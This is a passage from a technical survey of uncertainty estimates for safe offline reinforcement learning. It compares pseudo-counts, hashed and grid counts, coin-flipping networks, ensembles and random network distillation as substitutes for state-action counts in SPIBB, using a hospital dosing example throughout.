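Laroche and Tachet des Combes chose distances because they considered the published pseudo-count methods "costly and often finicky". The best known of these comes from *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), which introduced the term pseudo-count to deep reinforcement learning. The method needs a density model, which is trained on a sequence of observations and gives a probability to each possible observation, and the log is no longer needed after training.

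Let $\rho$ be the probability that the model gives to a pair $(s,a)$, and $\rho'$ the probability it gives after training once more on that same pair. The derivation assumes two unknown numbers, a pseudo-count $\hat N$ and a total $\hat n$, and requires that the one extra observation add one to each:

$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}.$$

The first equation gives $\hat n = \hat N/\rho$. Putting this into the second gives $\rho'(\hat N/\rho + 1) = \hat N + 1$, and collecting the terms in $\hat N$ yields

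$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}.$$

If a pair occurs 10 times in 1,000 samples and the model's probabilities match the observed frequencies, then $\rho = 10/1000 = 0.01$ and $\rho' = 11/1001 \approx 0.010989$. The pseudo-count is $\rho(1-\rho')/(\rho'-\rho) \approx (0.01 \times 0.989011)/0.000989011 = 10$. A small increase in probability after another observation indicates that the pair has already occurred many times. If the probability had risen from 0.01 to 0.02, the pseudo-count would have been 0.98, or about one visit.

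The formula works only if training on a pair never lowers its probability, a property called learning-positive. If the probability stays the same, the count is infinite, and if it falls, the count is negative. For images, whose probabilities are very small, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) uses the approximation $\hat N \approx (e^{PG}-1)^{-1}$, where the prediction gain $PG$ is $\log\rho' - \log\rho$. For the example above, this gives a count of 10.1.

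Martin and colleagues offer a density model small enough to work through by hand. It describes each state by a list of yes-or-no features and multiplies their separate probabilities. After $t$ observations, the probability of a feature value seen $k$ times is $(k+\frac12)/(t+1)$. Suppose the history is the state (0,1,0) three times over. Each feature value in it then has probability $3.5/4 = 7/8$, and each value not yet seen has probability $1/8$. The paper also considers a naive count, $t\rho$, which needs no extra training step. Applying both formulas to three states gives:

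| State | Times seen | Probability $\rho$ | Naive count $t\rho$ | Pseudo-count $\hat N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1,0) | 3 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| (1,1,0) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| (1,0,1) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.08 |

The state that shares two features with the history is partly counted as seen, and the one that shares none is hardly counted at all. Martin and colleagues found that the pseudo-count was usually larger than the naive count and led to better exploration. For baseline bootstrapping, the smaller count would be more cautious.

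### Moving a density model offline

The derivation was meant for a model that trains on observations one at a time, as they arrive. Each new observation should change the model less as data build up. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which applies the method with PixelCNN, a neural network that models images, notes that the theory requires the model's rate of learning to decay over time.

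An offline learner would normally train the density model on the whole log, in many passes, until it stops improving. To get $\rho'$, it then has to take one extra training step on the pair, record the new probability and restore the old weights. The learning rate affects the size of that step, and therefore the pseudo-count. In the example with 10 visits, the probability should rise by 0.000989, but the formula returns 20 if the step produces half that rise and 5 if it produces twice that rise. A threshold of 5 therefore has no definite meaning until someone has calibrated the step size on pairs whose true count is known.

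The extra steps also take time. With 10,000 transitions and 25 doses, counting every action in every next state takes 250,000 extra steps, and the deployed policy needs 25 more at each decision. Training the model on the log once, in its original order, would stay closer to the theory but may leave a neural model badly fitted.

The naive count avoids the extra step but depends on the probabilities themselves being accurate. For continuous measurements, a density model returns probability per unit of volume, so someone also has to decide how large a region counts as "the same state".

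### When density counts are too high

Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018) show in *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* that these pseudo-counts stay within constant factors of the real counts if the model's probabilities stay within constant factors of the observed frequencies, and the changes in those probabilities stay within constant factors of the changes in the frequencies. The three researchers consider it unrealistic to expect this for individual states, but it is more plausible for groups of similar states.

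Grouping brings an error of its own. Consider a model that treats ten states as interchangeable and divides the group's probability equally among them. One would hope that each state's pseudo-count equals the number of visits to the whole group, as when forty similar patients support a decision about one. Ali Taïga and colleagues prove that it is always higher. If the group has $N$ visits out of $n$ and contains $G$ states, each state's pseudo-count is

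$$\hat N = N \left( 1 + \frac{(G-1)(N+1)}{G\,(n-N)} \right).$$

With 1,000 observations, a group of ten states with 10 visits gives each state a pseudo-count of 10.1, which is harmless. The pseudo-count rises to 951 if the group has 500 visits, and to about 8,200 if it has 900, which is eight times the size of the log. The derivation assumes that another visit raises the count of one state, but this model raises the counts of all ten.

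The excess stays small as long as no group dominates. If a group holds at most a tenth of the observations, its pseudo-counts are at most 22% too high. A ward's log could break that condition if most records show stable patients on the lowest dose. But the affected pairs would have plenty of data, so the overcount would rarely move one across a threshold of 5 or 10. Overcounting can be more harmful for an exploring agent, because the bonus fades too early. In a one-step problem that Ali Taïga and colleagues built to show this, it can make the agent settle on a certain reward of 0.001 over a rare one worth 0.01 on average.

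They also derive a correction. Train the model on the pair twice, call the three successive probabilities $\rho$, $\rho'$ and $\rho''$, and let $\tau = \rho'-\rho$ and $\tau' = \rho''-\rho'$. Then

$$\tilde N = \frac{2\rho\,\tau'}{\rho''\,\tau - \rho\,\tau'}$$

equals the group's visit count exactly in the ten-state model above. It costs a second training step per query, and in their own grid-world experiment it made no noticeable difference.

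A more dangerous error for baseline bootstrapping is a high count for a state and action that never occurred together. The feature model of Martin and colleagues can produce this error because it treats features as independent. Suppose a log contains 100 patients on the same dose. Fifty have low blood pressure and a fast heart rate, and the other 50 have normal values for both. Each feature value has a frequency of one half, so a model that uses observed frequencies gives low blood pressure with a normal heart rate a probability of 0.25. The naive count is 25 and the pseudo-count is 37, but the true count is zero. Some patients do have this combination, such as some people who take beta blockers, and they may need different treatment. At any threshold mentioned so far, SPIBB-DQN would treat the dose as well tested for them.

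A neural density model need not assume independence, but it is not tested during training on combinations absent from the log, so its probabilities for them are extrapolations, as Q-values are. It would be unwise to remove the protection from a state-action pair because of a high density without checking that the log contains similar cases.

### Hash codes

Another approach divides the states into a finite number of bins and counts exactly how often each action was taken in each bin. Looking up a count then takes one calculation and one table access, however long the log is. The hospital would have to keep the table of counts but could delete the patient records.

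Tang and colleagues made the bins with SimHash, which draws $k$ random directions and records whether the state vector points along or against each one. The resulting $k$ bits are the state's code. Vectors separated by a small angle usually fall on the same side of a random direction, so they tend to share a code. A larger $k$ gives finer bins. Two states 10 degrees apart have about a 63% chance of sharing a code with 8 bits and a 40% chance with 16, so similar states often end up in different bins.

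SimHash compares vectors only by angle and ignores their length. If the engineer has centred the measurements on the average patient, a mildly ill patient and a severely ill one with the same pattern of deviations get the same code. Their counts are then pooled, which overstates how often severely ill patients were seen, and an accurate count matters most for them.

For images, Tang and colleagues also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. They rounded the compressed values to zeros and ones before hashing them. The network could reconstruct two different images from compressed values such as 0.6 and 0.7, but both round to 1, so they added random noise to the compressed values during training to force the network to spread them further apart.

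The results varied widely between Atari games. On Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long exploration before any reward, the agent scored 0 with hashed pixels, 75 with learned codes and 238 with hand-designed image features. An earlier agent with density-based pseudo-counts had scored 3,439. On Frostbite, the agent with learned codes scored 5,214 and the density-based agent scored 1,450. The agents used different learning algorithms, so we can't tell from these scores which counts were more accurate. The scores suggest that the choice of features matters as much as the counting.

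### Grid cells and codebooks in offline learning

Researchers have since used binned counts in offline learning, though for a different purpose from SPIBB's. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Count-MORL, which maps states to binary hash codes and penalises those with low counts. Count-MORL is model-based, meaning it learns a simulator from the log and uses it to train the policy. *Grid-Mapping Pseudo-Count Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Shen and Huang, 2024) criticises the method as complicated because it needs neural networks for both the simulator and the counting.

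Their own method, GPC-SAC, uses a plain grid. It divides the range of each state and action variable in the log into equal intervals and counts by cell. The learning algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy network alongside the Q-network and can handle continuous actions. For actions that the current policy proposes, GPC-SAC lowers the Q-value target by an amount proportional to

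$$u(s,a) = \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n(s,a)}},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the cell's count, $T$ measures how long training has run and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 3$ and $T = 1000$, a count of 4 gives a penalty of 3.9 and a count of 100 gives 0.8. Unlike the network version of RaMDP, this reaches actions that are missing from the log.

A grid separates neighbouring states that lie on either side of a boundary, and its number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each of the helicopter's four variables into ten intervals gives 10,000 cells, or 90,000 with the nine actions, but the log has only 10,000 transitions. Dividing forty patient measurements the same way would give $10^{40}$ cells. Shen and Huang avoid part of the problem by not dividing the states, since training uses only states from the log. SPIBB-DQN could not do the same because its policy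 also needs counts for new patients.

Chen and colleagues replace the grid with bins learned by a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQVAE). The encoder turns each state-action pair into 64 numbers and splits them into four groups. It then replaces each group with the nearest of the 256 vectors in a codebook. The labels of the four chosen vectors form the pair's code, so there are $256^4$, or about 4.3 billion, possible codes.

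A counting Bloom filter stores the counts. It uses several hash functions to assign each code to several counters and returns the lowest counter value. Its memory use is fixed, at 0.2 GB in these experiments. Two codes can share a counter, so the filter may overcount, but it never undercounts.

This method is sensitive to the number of codebooks and to how the stored vectors are trained. On one dataset, training failed to converge with one or two codebooks, while four and eight worked about equally well. Ordinary training also left about 40% of the stored vectors unused. Chen and colleagues fixed this with fuzzy clustering, which moves every stored vector a little towards each new data point, in proportion to how close it is. Without fuzzy clustering, training failed even with four or eight codebooks.

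Both papers report scores on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. The table compares their scores with those of PBRL, which penalises disagreement among ten Q-networks.

| Task | PBRL | Grid counts | Codebook counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking and running, mean of 15 datasets | 74 | 78 | 83 |
| Small maze | 87 | 141 | 137 |
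| Medium maze | 71 | 104 | 179 |
| Large maze | 65 | 134 | 232 |
| Robot hand: pen | 138 | 119 | 120 |
| Robot hand: hammer | 128 | 96 | 86 |
| Robot hand: door | 96 | 101 | 103 |

Counting works best in the mazes, which have only two action variables. On the robot hand, which has 24 to 28, it performs clearly worse than PBRL on two of three tasks. Shen and Huang reduced the grid for the hand to one interval per action variable, so the counts must barely distinguish one ordinary action from another. Learned codebooks did not solve this problem either. On the walking tasks, a penalty based on random networks, covered with the ensemble methods in the next section, averaged 82, almost as high as the codebooks.

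Grid counts are cheap, however. A round of training took 48 seconds with GPC-SAC, 42 with plain SAC and 179 with PBRL.

These scores are weaker evidence about SPIBB than they seem, because the counts are used to penalize values, not to constrain the policy. A penalty changes gradually with the count. If the true count is 4 and the estimate is 6, $1/\sqrt{n}$ falls from 0.50 to 0.41. In SPIBB with a threshold of 5, the same error makes the policy ignore the baseline instead of copying it. The benchmark scores are also averages over five random seeds, so they don't measure how often a policy performs worse than the one that collected the data.

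Another difficulty is that these methods appear to count actions that the learning policy proposes, even if nobody has tried them and the log has not grown. Shen and Huang define $n$ as the number of times a pair "has been selected", and both papers describe penalties that shrink during training. This would defeat the purpose of baseline bootstrapping, because the agent could remove an action from the bootstrapped set merely by considering it often enough. When using a grid or codebook from these methods in SPIBB, filling it once from the log and then freezing it would avoid this problem.

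Chen and colleagues checked their counts against true counts on grid worlds of 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 cells, and the two matched exactly after 10,000 random moves. But the states in these grids were already discrete, so the check tested the Bloom filter but not whether the encoder groups continuous states sensibly.

### Counts from random coin flips

*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) introduces a coin-flipping network that learns counts through ordinary regression, without a density model. Lobel et al. criticise density-based counts as hard to implement and sensitive to the network's architecture and learning rate.

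For every visit to a state, the method flips $d$ coins and records each result as +1 or −1. A network then learns to predict the recorded flips from the state. The flips are random, so the network cannot predict them individually, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average. For a state with $n$ visits, the average of $n$ flips has mean zero and variance $1/n$. The squared predictions, averaged over the $d$ coins, therefore estimate the inverse count:

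$$\frac{1}{\hat N(s)} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j(s)^2,$$

where $f_j(s)$ is the network's prediction for coin $j$. If four visits give +1, +1, −1 and +1 for one coin, the average is 0.5 and its square is 0.25, which is exactly one quarter. Another coin may come up heads twice and tails twice, which gives zero and would suggest an infinite count. Several coins are needed to even this out. As *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) notes, using $d$ coins divides the variance of the estimate by $d$. The typical error of the estimated inverse count is about 30% with 20 coins and 10% with 200.

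This construction suits a fixed log much better than the density formula does, because it does not depend on the order of the data or on a decaying learning rate, and the network can pass over the log as often as necessary. The network can count state-action pairs if it takes the action as an extra input or has a separate set of outputs for each action. The coins should be flipped once per logged transition and the results stored. With fresh flips on every pass, the averages would shrink towards zero and the counts would grow with the length of training.

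For states unlike any in the log, the formula can still return a very large count, because the network has no flips to average there and its predictions may be near zero. The network should therefore start with large predictions everywhere, so that only training on data lowers them. Even then, training on some states may lower the predictions for others that have little in common with them.

Lobel and colleagues report that their counts were significantly closer to the true counts than those of earlier methods. Used as an exploration bonus, their counts also outperformed existing approaches on most of nine hard tasks, including Montezuma's Revenge. The 2025 paper on language models uses the same network to estimate how often similar prompts and responses have occurred in training. The method looks promising for SPIBB in theory, but both papers use it online. Their results don't establish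 how accurate it is for rare actions in a fixed log, where a SPIBB threshold would depend on that accuracy.

### Which count to use

For states with a few meaningful measurements, the sum of similarities is the best starting point. It is the only construction here with results in SPIBB-DQN, and its errors are easy to inspect because a doctor can look at the forty patients behind a count and judge whether they resemble the current one. The engineer has to scale the measurements and choose the cut-off distance before choosing the threshold, because the threshold has no meaning without them. If the log is too large to search, a grid over the same measurements is a reasonable substitute.

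Distances between pixels are not very useful for images. Coin flips with separate outputs for each action seem most suitable, ahead of density models, whose counts depend on the training step size. A simple check is to copy some transitions five times, give each copy its own coin flips, retrain the network and see whether their counts rise by about five. This tests the counting but not the similarity measure the network has learned, so it also helps to check the counts of images known to be missing from the log.

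These methods must be adapted for continuous actions. The similarity rule treats two infusion rates that differ in the third decimal place as different actions, so nearly every count would be zero or one. The simplest remedy is to divide the range into a few levels, as the sepsis task does with its 25 doses. SPIBB-DQN then works as before, although the top level may combine high and extreme doses. If the levels would be too coarse, or the action has dozens of components like the robot hand's, a joint count over states and actions can still be used in a value penalty. In these cases, however, the results on the pen and hammer tasks favour an ensemble.

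## Using ensembles and random networks instead of counts

A pseudo-count measures how much data lies near a state and action. Another way to find where data is scarce is to train several networks on the log and measure how much their outputs differ, which requires neither a distance between states nor a density model. This difference gives an uncertainty estimate $\hat u(s,a)$, which should be high where the log contains little data. If the estimate behaves like $c/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ for some constant $c$, it can replace the count, because a count below $N_\wedge$ then corresponds to an estimate above $c/\sqrt{N_\wedge}$.

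### Why networks disagree, and when they fail to

Each network in the group (an ensemble) starts with random weights, so before training it computes an arbitrary function. Training pulls that function towards the targets at the logged states and, less strongly, at similar ones. Elsewhere the starting function survives. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, work with infinitely wide networks, for which the outcome of training has an exact formula. With a single training example $x_1$ and target $y$, it reduces to

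$$f(x) = f_0(x) + k\,\big(y - f_0(x_1)\big),$$

where $f_0$ is the function before training and $k$ measures how alike the network treats $x$ and $x_1$. At $x_1$ itself $k=1$, so every network returns $y$. For an unrelated input $k=0$, and every network returns its own random starting value. If the starting values have variance 1 and correlation $k$, the variance between trained networks is $1-k^2$, which is 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9 and 0.75 at 0.5.

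The formula also shows how disagreement can fail as a measure of uncertainty. If the network treats two patients as nearly identical ($k$ close to 1) although they differ in the one measurement that matters, the ensemble's predictions for the second patient will agree without any relevant data. If all the starting functions are close to zero, the networks' predictions will differ little anywhere.

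A third failure matters most for a method built on counts. Networks that fit the log exactly all make the same prediction at a state after one visit, so their disagreement is zero there and stays zero after 100 visits. Training each network on a resampled copy of the log helps, since the spread between networks then shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits. But if only two patients received a dose and both recovered, every copy that includes either of them shows only recoveries for that dose, and the networks trained on those copies agree from only two cases.

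The Q-networks in an ensemble may also share training targets, in which case any error in those targets affects them all. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that SAC-N, which trains all its Q-networks towards the lowest value that any of them gives, often needs a large ensemble for stable performance. Its successor, EDAC, adds a training term to increase the differences between the networks. SAC-N can require up to 500 Q-networks and EDAC up to 50, according to *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov et al., 2023).

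### Lack of data and chance outcomes

Suppose 1,000 similar patients received the same dose and half of them recovered. Nobody can predict whether the next patient will recover, but the recovery rate is known to within about 1.6 percentage points (one standard error). With only four patients, the standard error would be 25 points. Uncertainty due to chance in the environment is called aleatoric, and uncertainty due to lack of data is called epistemic. Only epistemic uncertainty should make the agent fall back on the baseline. If the agent also copied the baseline when a well-tested dose had variable results, it would give up a possible improvement, and it would keep doing so however much data it collected.

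A network's error in predicting outcomes mixes uncertainty from limited data with randomness in the outcomes themselves. For a recovery rate of one half, the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the log grows. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) mention the same weakness in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*. In exploration it is called the "noisy-TV problem", where an agent rewarded for prediction errors can get stuck watching something random.

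One remedy is to have the networks predict something unrelated to outcomes, so that randomness in the environment doesn't affect the score. But then the score, like a plain count, ignores how variable the outcomes are, even though a dose with erratic effects must be tested on more patients than a predictable one to estimate its average effect equally precisely.

### The estimator in deep-SPIBB

David Brandfonbrener, Remi Tachet des Combes and Romain Laroche took this approach for deep-SPIBB in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted a method that other researchers had designed for supervised learning. Their estimator first scores states alone:

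1. Create $B = 5$ pairs of networks. In each pair, the prior network $p_i$ keeps its random starting weights for good, while the weights of $f_i$ can change. Both take a state and return $M = 64$ numbers.
2. Train each $f_i$ on the logged states to match the output of $p_i$, shifted by random noise with a scale of 0.1.
3. For any state, compute each pair's mean squared difference, $e_i(s) = \frac{1}{M}\lVert f_i(s) - p_i(s)\rVert^2$.
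4. Combine the five results into

$$\hat u(s) = \sqrt{\bar e(s) + \alpha\,\mathrm{sd}(e(s))},$$

where $\bar e$ is their mean, $\mathrm{sd}$ their standard deviation and $\alpha = 1$. If the five differences are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, the mean is 0.02, the standard deviation 0.0063 and the score 0.16.

Although the method uses an ensemble, the score compares each network with its own prior, not with the other networks. Far from the data, $f_i$ has not been trained to match $p_i$, so the difference between them stays large.

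The noise makes the score depend on the number of visits. A state that occurs $n$ times has $n$ different targets, and the best fit is the prior's output plus the average of the $n$ noise values. The squared size of that average is about $0.1^2/n$, so the score is close to $0.1/\sqrt n$, or 0.1 after one visit, 0.05 after four and 0.01 after a hundred. With 64 outputs, the standard deviation term adds about 8%. Without the noise, a large enough network could match its prior exactly at a state that occurs once, and the score would be zero. The coin-flipping network uses the same principle, and here too each transition has to keep its noise throughout training.

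### What the proof about prior networks covers

Deep-SPIBB adapts a method from *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues, 2019). The paper's main theorem is that the method's uncertainty score is never lower than the posterior variance of a hypothetical Bayesian learner. Such a learner starts with a probability distribution over possible functions and updates it with the data. Its posterior variance at a given state is the variance that remains after the update.

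The core of the argument takes a few lines. Draw a function $p$ from the starting distribution and reveal only its values at the logged states. Of all the ways to guess $p(s)$ from those values, the conditional mean has the lowest expected squared error, and that error is the posterior variance. A trained network is just one more way of guessing, so it cannot do better:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(s) - p(s))^2\big] \;\ge\; \mathrm{Var}\big(p(s) \mid p(s_1), \dots, p(s_N)\big).$$

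If the starting distribution is a Gaussian process, as it is for infinitely wide random networks, the right-hand side depends on where the logged states are but not on the function's values there. It therefore also equals the Bayesian learner's variance for the real function that the hospital wants to know. Bad training can only raise the left-hand side, so it makes the score more conservative.

The inequality holds on average over random priors, but deep-SPIBB draws only five, so its score includes a standard deviation as a margin for error. The theorem also assumes that the unknown function comes from the same distribution as the random networks, which is more doubtful. Nobody knows whether patients' responses to a dose look like the output of such a network. If they don't, the Bayesian learner may itself be overconfident, and the theorem would still hold but wouldn't protect against that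 overconfidence.

Ciosek and colleagues also prove that the score goes to zero as data accumulate. This result requires a predictor that can fit its prior on the logged data. Nikulin and colleagues report that Ciosek and colleagues advise making the predictor at least as large as the prior. Deep-SPIBB follows this advice on Atari games, where the prior has one layer fewer than the predictor. Brandfonbrener and colleagues do not claim the tabular method's guarantee for their scores.

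### Adding the action

The score so far covers only states, and a familiar state can still have untried actions. Deep-SPIBB therefore divides the state score by the square root of the estimated probability that the data-collecting policy takes the action:

$$\hat u(s,a) = \frac{\hat u(s)}{\sqrt{\hat\beta(a \mid s)}}.$$

Here $\hat\beta$ is a classifier trained to predict the logged action from the state. The formula comes from the case where exact counts exist. There the state score would be $c/\sqrt{n(s)}$ and the action's estimated probability $n(s,a)/n(s)$, which gives

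$$\frac{c/\sqrt{n(s)}}{\sqrt{n(s,a)/n(s)}} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}.$$

If a state occurs 100 times and one dose accounts for 4 of them, the state score is $c/\sqrt{100} = c/10$ and the dose's probability in that state is 0.04. Dividing the score by $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$ gives $c/2$, which equals $c/\sqrt{4}$.

The factored form is attractive because predicting an action from a state is ordinary supervised learning, whereas a joint score has to reflect how common every combination of state and action is. But the implied count is $n(s)\,\hat\beta(a \mid s)$, so classifier errors can add observations that the log doesn't contain. Suppose the log has 1,000 similar patients, none of whom received the highest dose, and the classifier gives that dose a probability of 1%. The implied count is 10, enough to pass a threshold of 5. Classifiers of this kind never return exactly zero, so the danger grows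 with the number of similar patients. It would be sensible to check low-probability actions in common states against the log.

Brandfonbrener and his co-authors compared three scores on Seaquest, an Atari game in which the state is an image. The factored score did much better than a score from networks that took the state and action together. So did $1/\sqrt{\hat\beta(a \mid s)}$, which leaves out the state score. They suggest that familiarity with the state may not matter much in Seaquest, or that the networks may estimate it so poorly from images that it adds little.

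Either way, the experiment gives no reason to trust the state term on images. This is a serious gap because action probability alone cannot distinguish scarce data from plentiful data. An action with a probability of 10% gets the same score in a state with 10 visits as in one with 10,000, even though it was taken once in the first state and 1,000 times in the second. Judging by this one game, the method worked mostly by measuring how unusual an action is for the old policy.

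### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018 as an exploration bonus, trains a predictor network to match a fixed random target network on the data. The squared error between their outputs is the score. RND amounts to the deep-SPIBB scheme with one pair of networks and no noise.

In theory, a single RND pair can replace an ensemble. Zanger and colleagues proved that for infinitely wide networks with $K$ outputs, half the mean squared error of RND has the same distribution as the variance between $K+1$ separately trained networks. A pair with 64 outputs can thus replace 65 networks. In a small test with 10 training points and 5,000 test points, the gap between the two measures shrank as the networks became wider. It remains open whether the result holds for networks of ordinary width, which learn their own features during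 training.

Because of this equivalence, RND, like the ensemble, can't measure how often a state was visited. A predictor trained to convergence has no error at a state that appears even once in its training data, so the score can separate seen states from unseen ones, but not a state observed in 3 patients from one observed in 300.

### The dispute over unfamiliar actions

Researchers came to disagree about whether RND can separate even seen actions from unseen ones. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) proposed turning exploration bonuses into penalties for offline learning, and RND was the natural candidate. But when they tested it on a log from a simulated two-legged walker, RND gave the logged actions almost the same scores as three kinds of altered action: random ones, logged ones with added noise, and logged ones shuffled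 between states.

They explained that RND had been designed for images and a short list of actions, where random networks are known to pick out meaningful features, and does not carry over easily to continuous control. They instead used an autoencoder that reconstructs the action from the state and a compressed code. Its reconstruction error was mostly higher for altered actions, and it grew with the amount of noise.

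Nikulin and colleagues repeated the test on the same log and got the opposite result. RND separated random and noisy actions from logged ones about as well as 25 trained Q-networks did. They found one possible explanation in the earlier code, where the predictor had two fewer layers than the target and so may have been too small to match it even on the logged data. The 2021 paper does not list its final settings, so the cause remains uncertain.

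However, plain RND still produced poor policies when used as a penalty. To find out why, Nikulin and colleagues removed the Q-networks and trained a policy only to minimise the RND score. Logged actions have the lowest scores, so the policy should have learned to copy them, but it did not, and at times it moved further away from them. The problem was the conditioning, which is how the target network combines state and action. Joining them into one input vector gave a score whose gradient pointed in erratic directions, at least in a toy problem small enough to plot. With feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), in which the state scales and shifts the values the network computes from the action, the gradient was smooth and the policy learned to copy the logged actions.

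The two halves of this reply are not equally relevant to baseline bootstrapping. An agent with 25 doses computes 25 scores and compares each with a threshold, so it never has to follow a gradient, and the conditioning problem that Nikulin and colleagues solved does not arise in that form. The agent does need scores that separate familiar doses from unfamiliar ones, but the repeated test did not include shuffled actions. These are the closest match to the hospital's problem, in which a dose is normal for other patients but nobody has given it to patients like this one. Random actions are easier to recognise as unfamiliar.

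### Recovering counts from random targets

Yang and colleagues tried to remove RND's blindness to repetition. Their version, distributional RND (DRND), has several fixed random networks, and each time an input occurs, one of them, chosen at random, supplies the target. After $n$ visits the best prediction $f$ is the average of $n$ random draws. If the targets at that input have mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, then $f^2$ is on average $\mu^2 + v/n$, and so

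$$\frac{f^2 - \mu^2}{v}$$

is on average $1/n$. Both $\mu$ and $v$ come directly from the fixed networks, so no separate table or density model is necessary.

A small example shows how noisy the formula is. Suppose two networks give the targets 1 and 3, so that $\mu = 2$ and $v = 1$. After four visits with the targets 1, 1, 3 and 1, the prediction is 1.5 and the formula gives −1.75, which is impossible for an inverse count. With 3, 3, 1 and 3 it gives 2.25. The average over all sixteen possible sequences is exactly 0.25, the correct inverse count. The alternative $(f-\mu)^2/v$, which subtracts the mean before squaring, also averages $1/n$, but it cannot be negative and gives 0.25 for both sequences. With targets of +1 and −1, as in the coin-flipping network, the mean is zero and the two formulas coincide. Yang and colleagues identify that network as a special case of their method.

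The DRND paper acknowledges that the estimate varies a great deal when $n$ is small, and therefore adds a second term, the squared distance between the prediction and the mean target. This variance is a problem for SPIBB, whose thresholds are small counts. In the paper's tests on 100 randomly generated datasets, the combined score matched $1/\sqrt n$ about twice as closely as RND's did, with a KL divergence (zero for a perfect match) of 0.048 for DRND and 0.095 for RND. For offline use, the chosen target would again have to stay fixed for each transition.

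Both groups added their scores to soft actor-critic as value penalties and reported results on the D4RL datasets. The table gives mean scores for 18 walking and running datasets and for six in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze.

| Method | How it limits risk | Walking and running | Ant mazes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | lowers values of unlogged actions | 73.6 | 50.6 | Nikulin and colleagues |
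| SAC-N | up to 500 Q-networks | 84.4 | not reported | Nikulin and colleagues |
| EDAC | up to 50 Q-networks | 85.2 | not reported | Nikulin and colleagues |
| SAC-RND | RND with FiLM | 85.2 | 76.6 | Nikulin and colleagues |
| SAC-RND | RND with FiLM | 82.6 | 60.9 | Yang and colleagues |
| ReBRAC | keeps close to logged actions | 81.2 | 76.8 | Yang and colleagues |
| SAC-DRND | distributional RND | 86.0 | 76.0 | Yang and colleagues |

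On the walking tasks, one pair of random networks does about as well as hundreds of Q-networks, which settles the practical side of the dispute in RND's favour. Its results on the mazes are less consistent. SAC-RND averaged 76.6 there over four random seeds in the 2023 paper but 60.9 over ten seeds in the 2024 paper, which took the figure from another 2023 paper led by Denis Tarasov, a co-author of the SAC-RND paper. Other differences may have contributed, but the results clearly depend on the random seed, since the ten-seed mean on one maze was 38.5 with a standard deviation of 29.4. DRND scored 86.2 on that maze with a standard deviation of 5.4. For anyone who will train one policy and deploy it, this consistency matters more than the higher average. However, ReBRAC does as well on the mazes without an uncertainty estimate.

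### Tests from 2025 and 2026

An RND score is local, meaning that it measures how familiar a state and action are but not whether they lead somewhere unfamiliar. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and Oren, 2025) adapts RND so that the prediction error also reflects the uncertainty a policy will encounter later. The method matched large ensembles on difficult offline problems with several tasks, using much less computation. Plain RND is the closer substitute for SPIBB's counts, which are also local, but the newer score could improve a value penalty.

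The main complaint about ensembles is still how much computation they need. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that Q-networks trained on resampled data give similar values where data are plentiful and diverse values where they are scarce, and presents its own network as a way to get the same signal with less computation. However, Nikulin and colleagues cite earlier work in which none of the popular methods for making ensembles more efficient matched ordinary ensembles in offline learning.

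Random networks can overgeneralise, meaning that the predictor matches the target even on inputs unlike anything in the log. Nikulin and colleagues sometimes saw this when the predictor was larger than the target. Because a predictor that is too small fails to match the target even on familiar inputs, they made the two networks the same size. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026) addresses overgeneralisation through the design of the random target. For baseline bootstrapping, overgeneralisation is the more dangerous of the two errors, because a low score on an unfamiliar patient removes the baseline's protection where it is needed.

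The scores also have no natural unit. *UNIQ* (2026) notes that the scale of ensemble disagreement depends on the task, and corrects for this with conformal calibration, which sets cut-offs from the scores of held-out data. Deep-SPIBB uses a simpler method, dividing each score by the average on a batch of logged data, so that 1 means "as uncertain as a typical logged case". This makes a limit chosen for one log comparable on another, though a log of mostly rare cases would raise the average and make every new patient look familiar.

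## Limiting policy change by the amount of uncertainty

A count threshold divides actions into two groups and treats all actions within a group alike. With a threshold of 12, SPIBB-DQN may stop using a dose that 12 similar patients received, but it must not change the probability of a dose that only 11 received. The same restriction applies to a dose that only one received. In Soft-SPIBB, Nadjahi and colleagues replaced the threshold with a limit on the total change in each state. The new policy may change the probability of any action that has some data, but a change counts more toward the limit where data are thinner.

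### From a threshold to a budget

Let $u(s,a)$ be the uncertainty of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varepsilon$ the budget. In every state, the new policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{a} u(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big| \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

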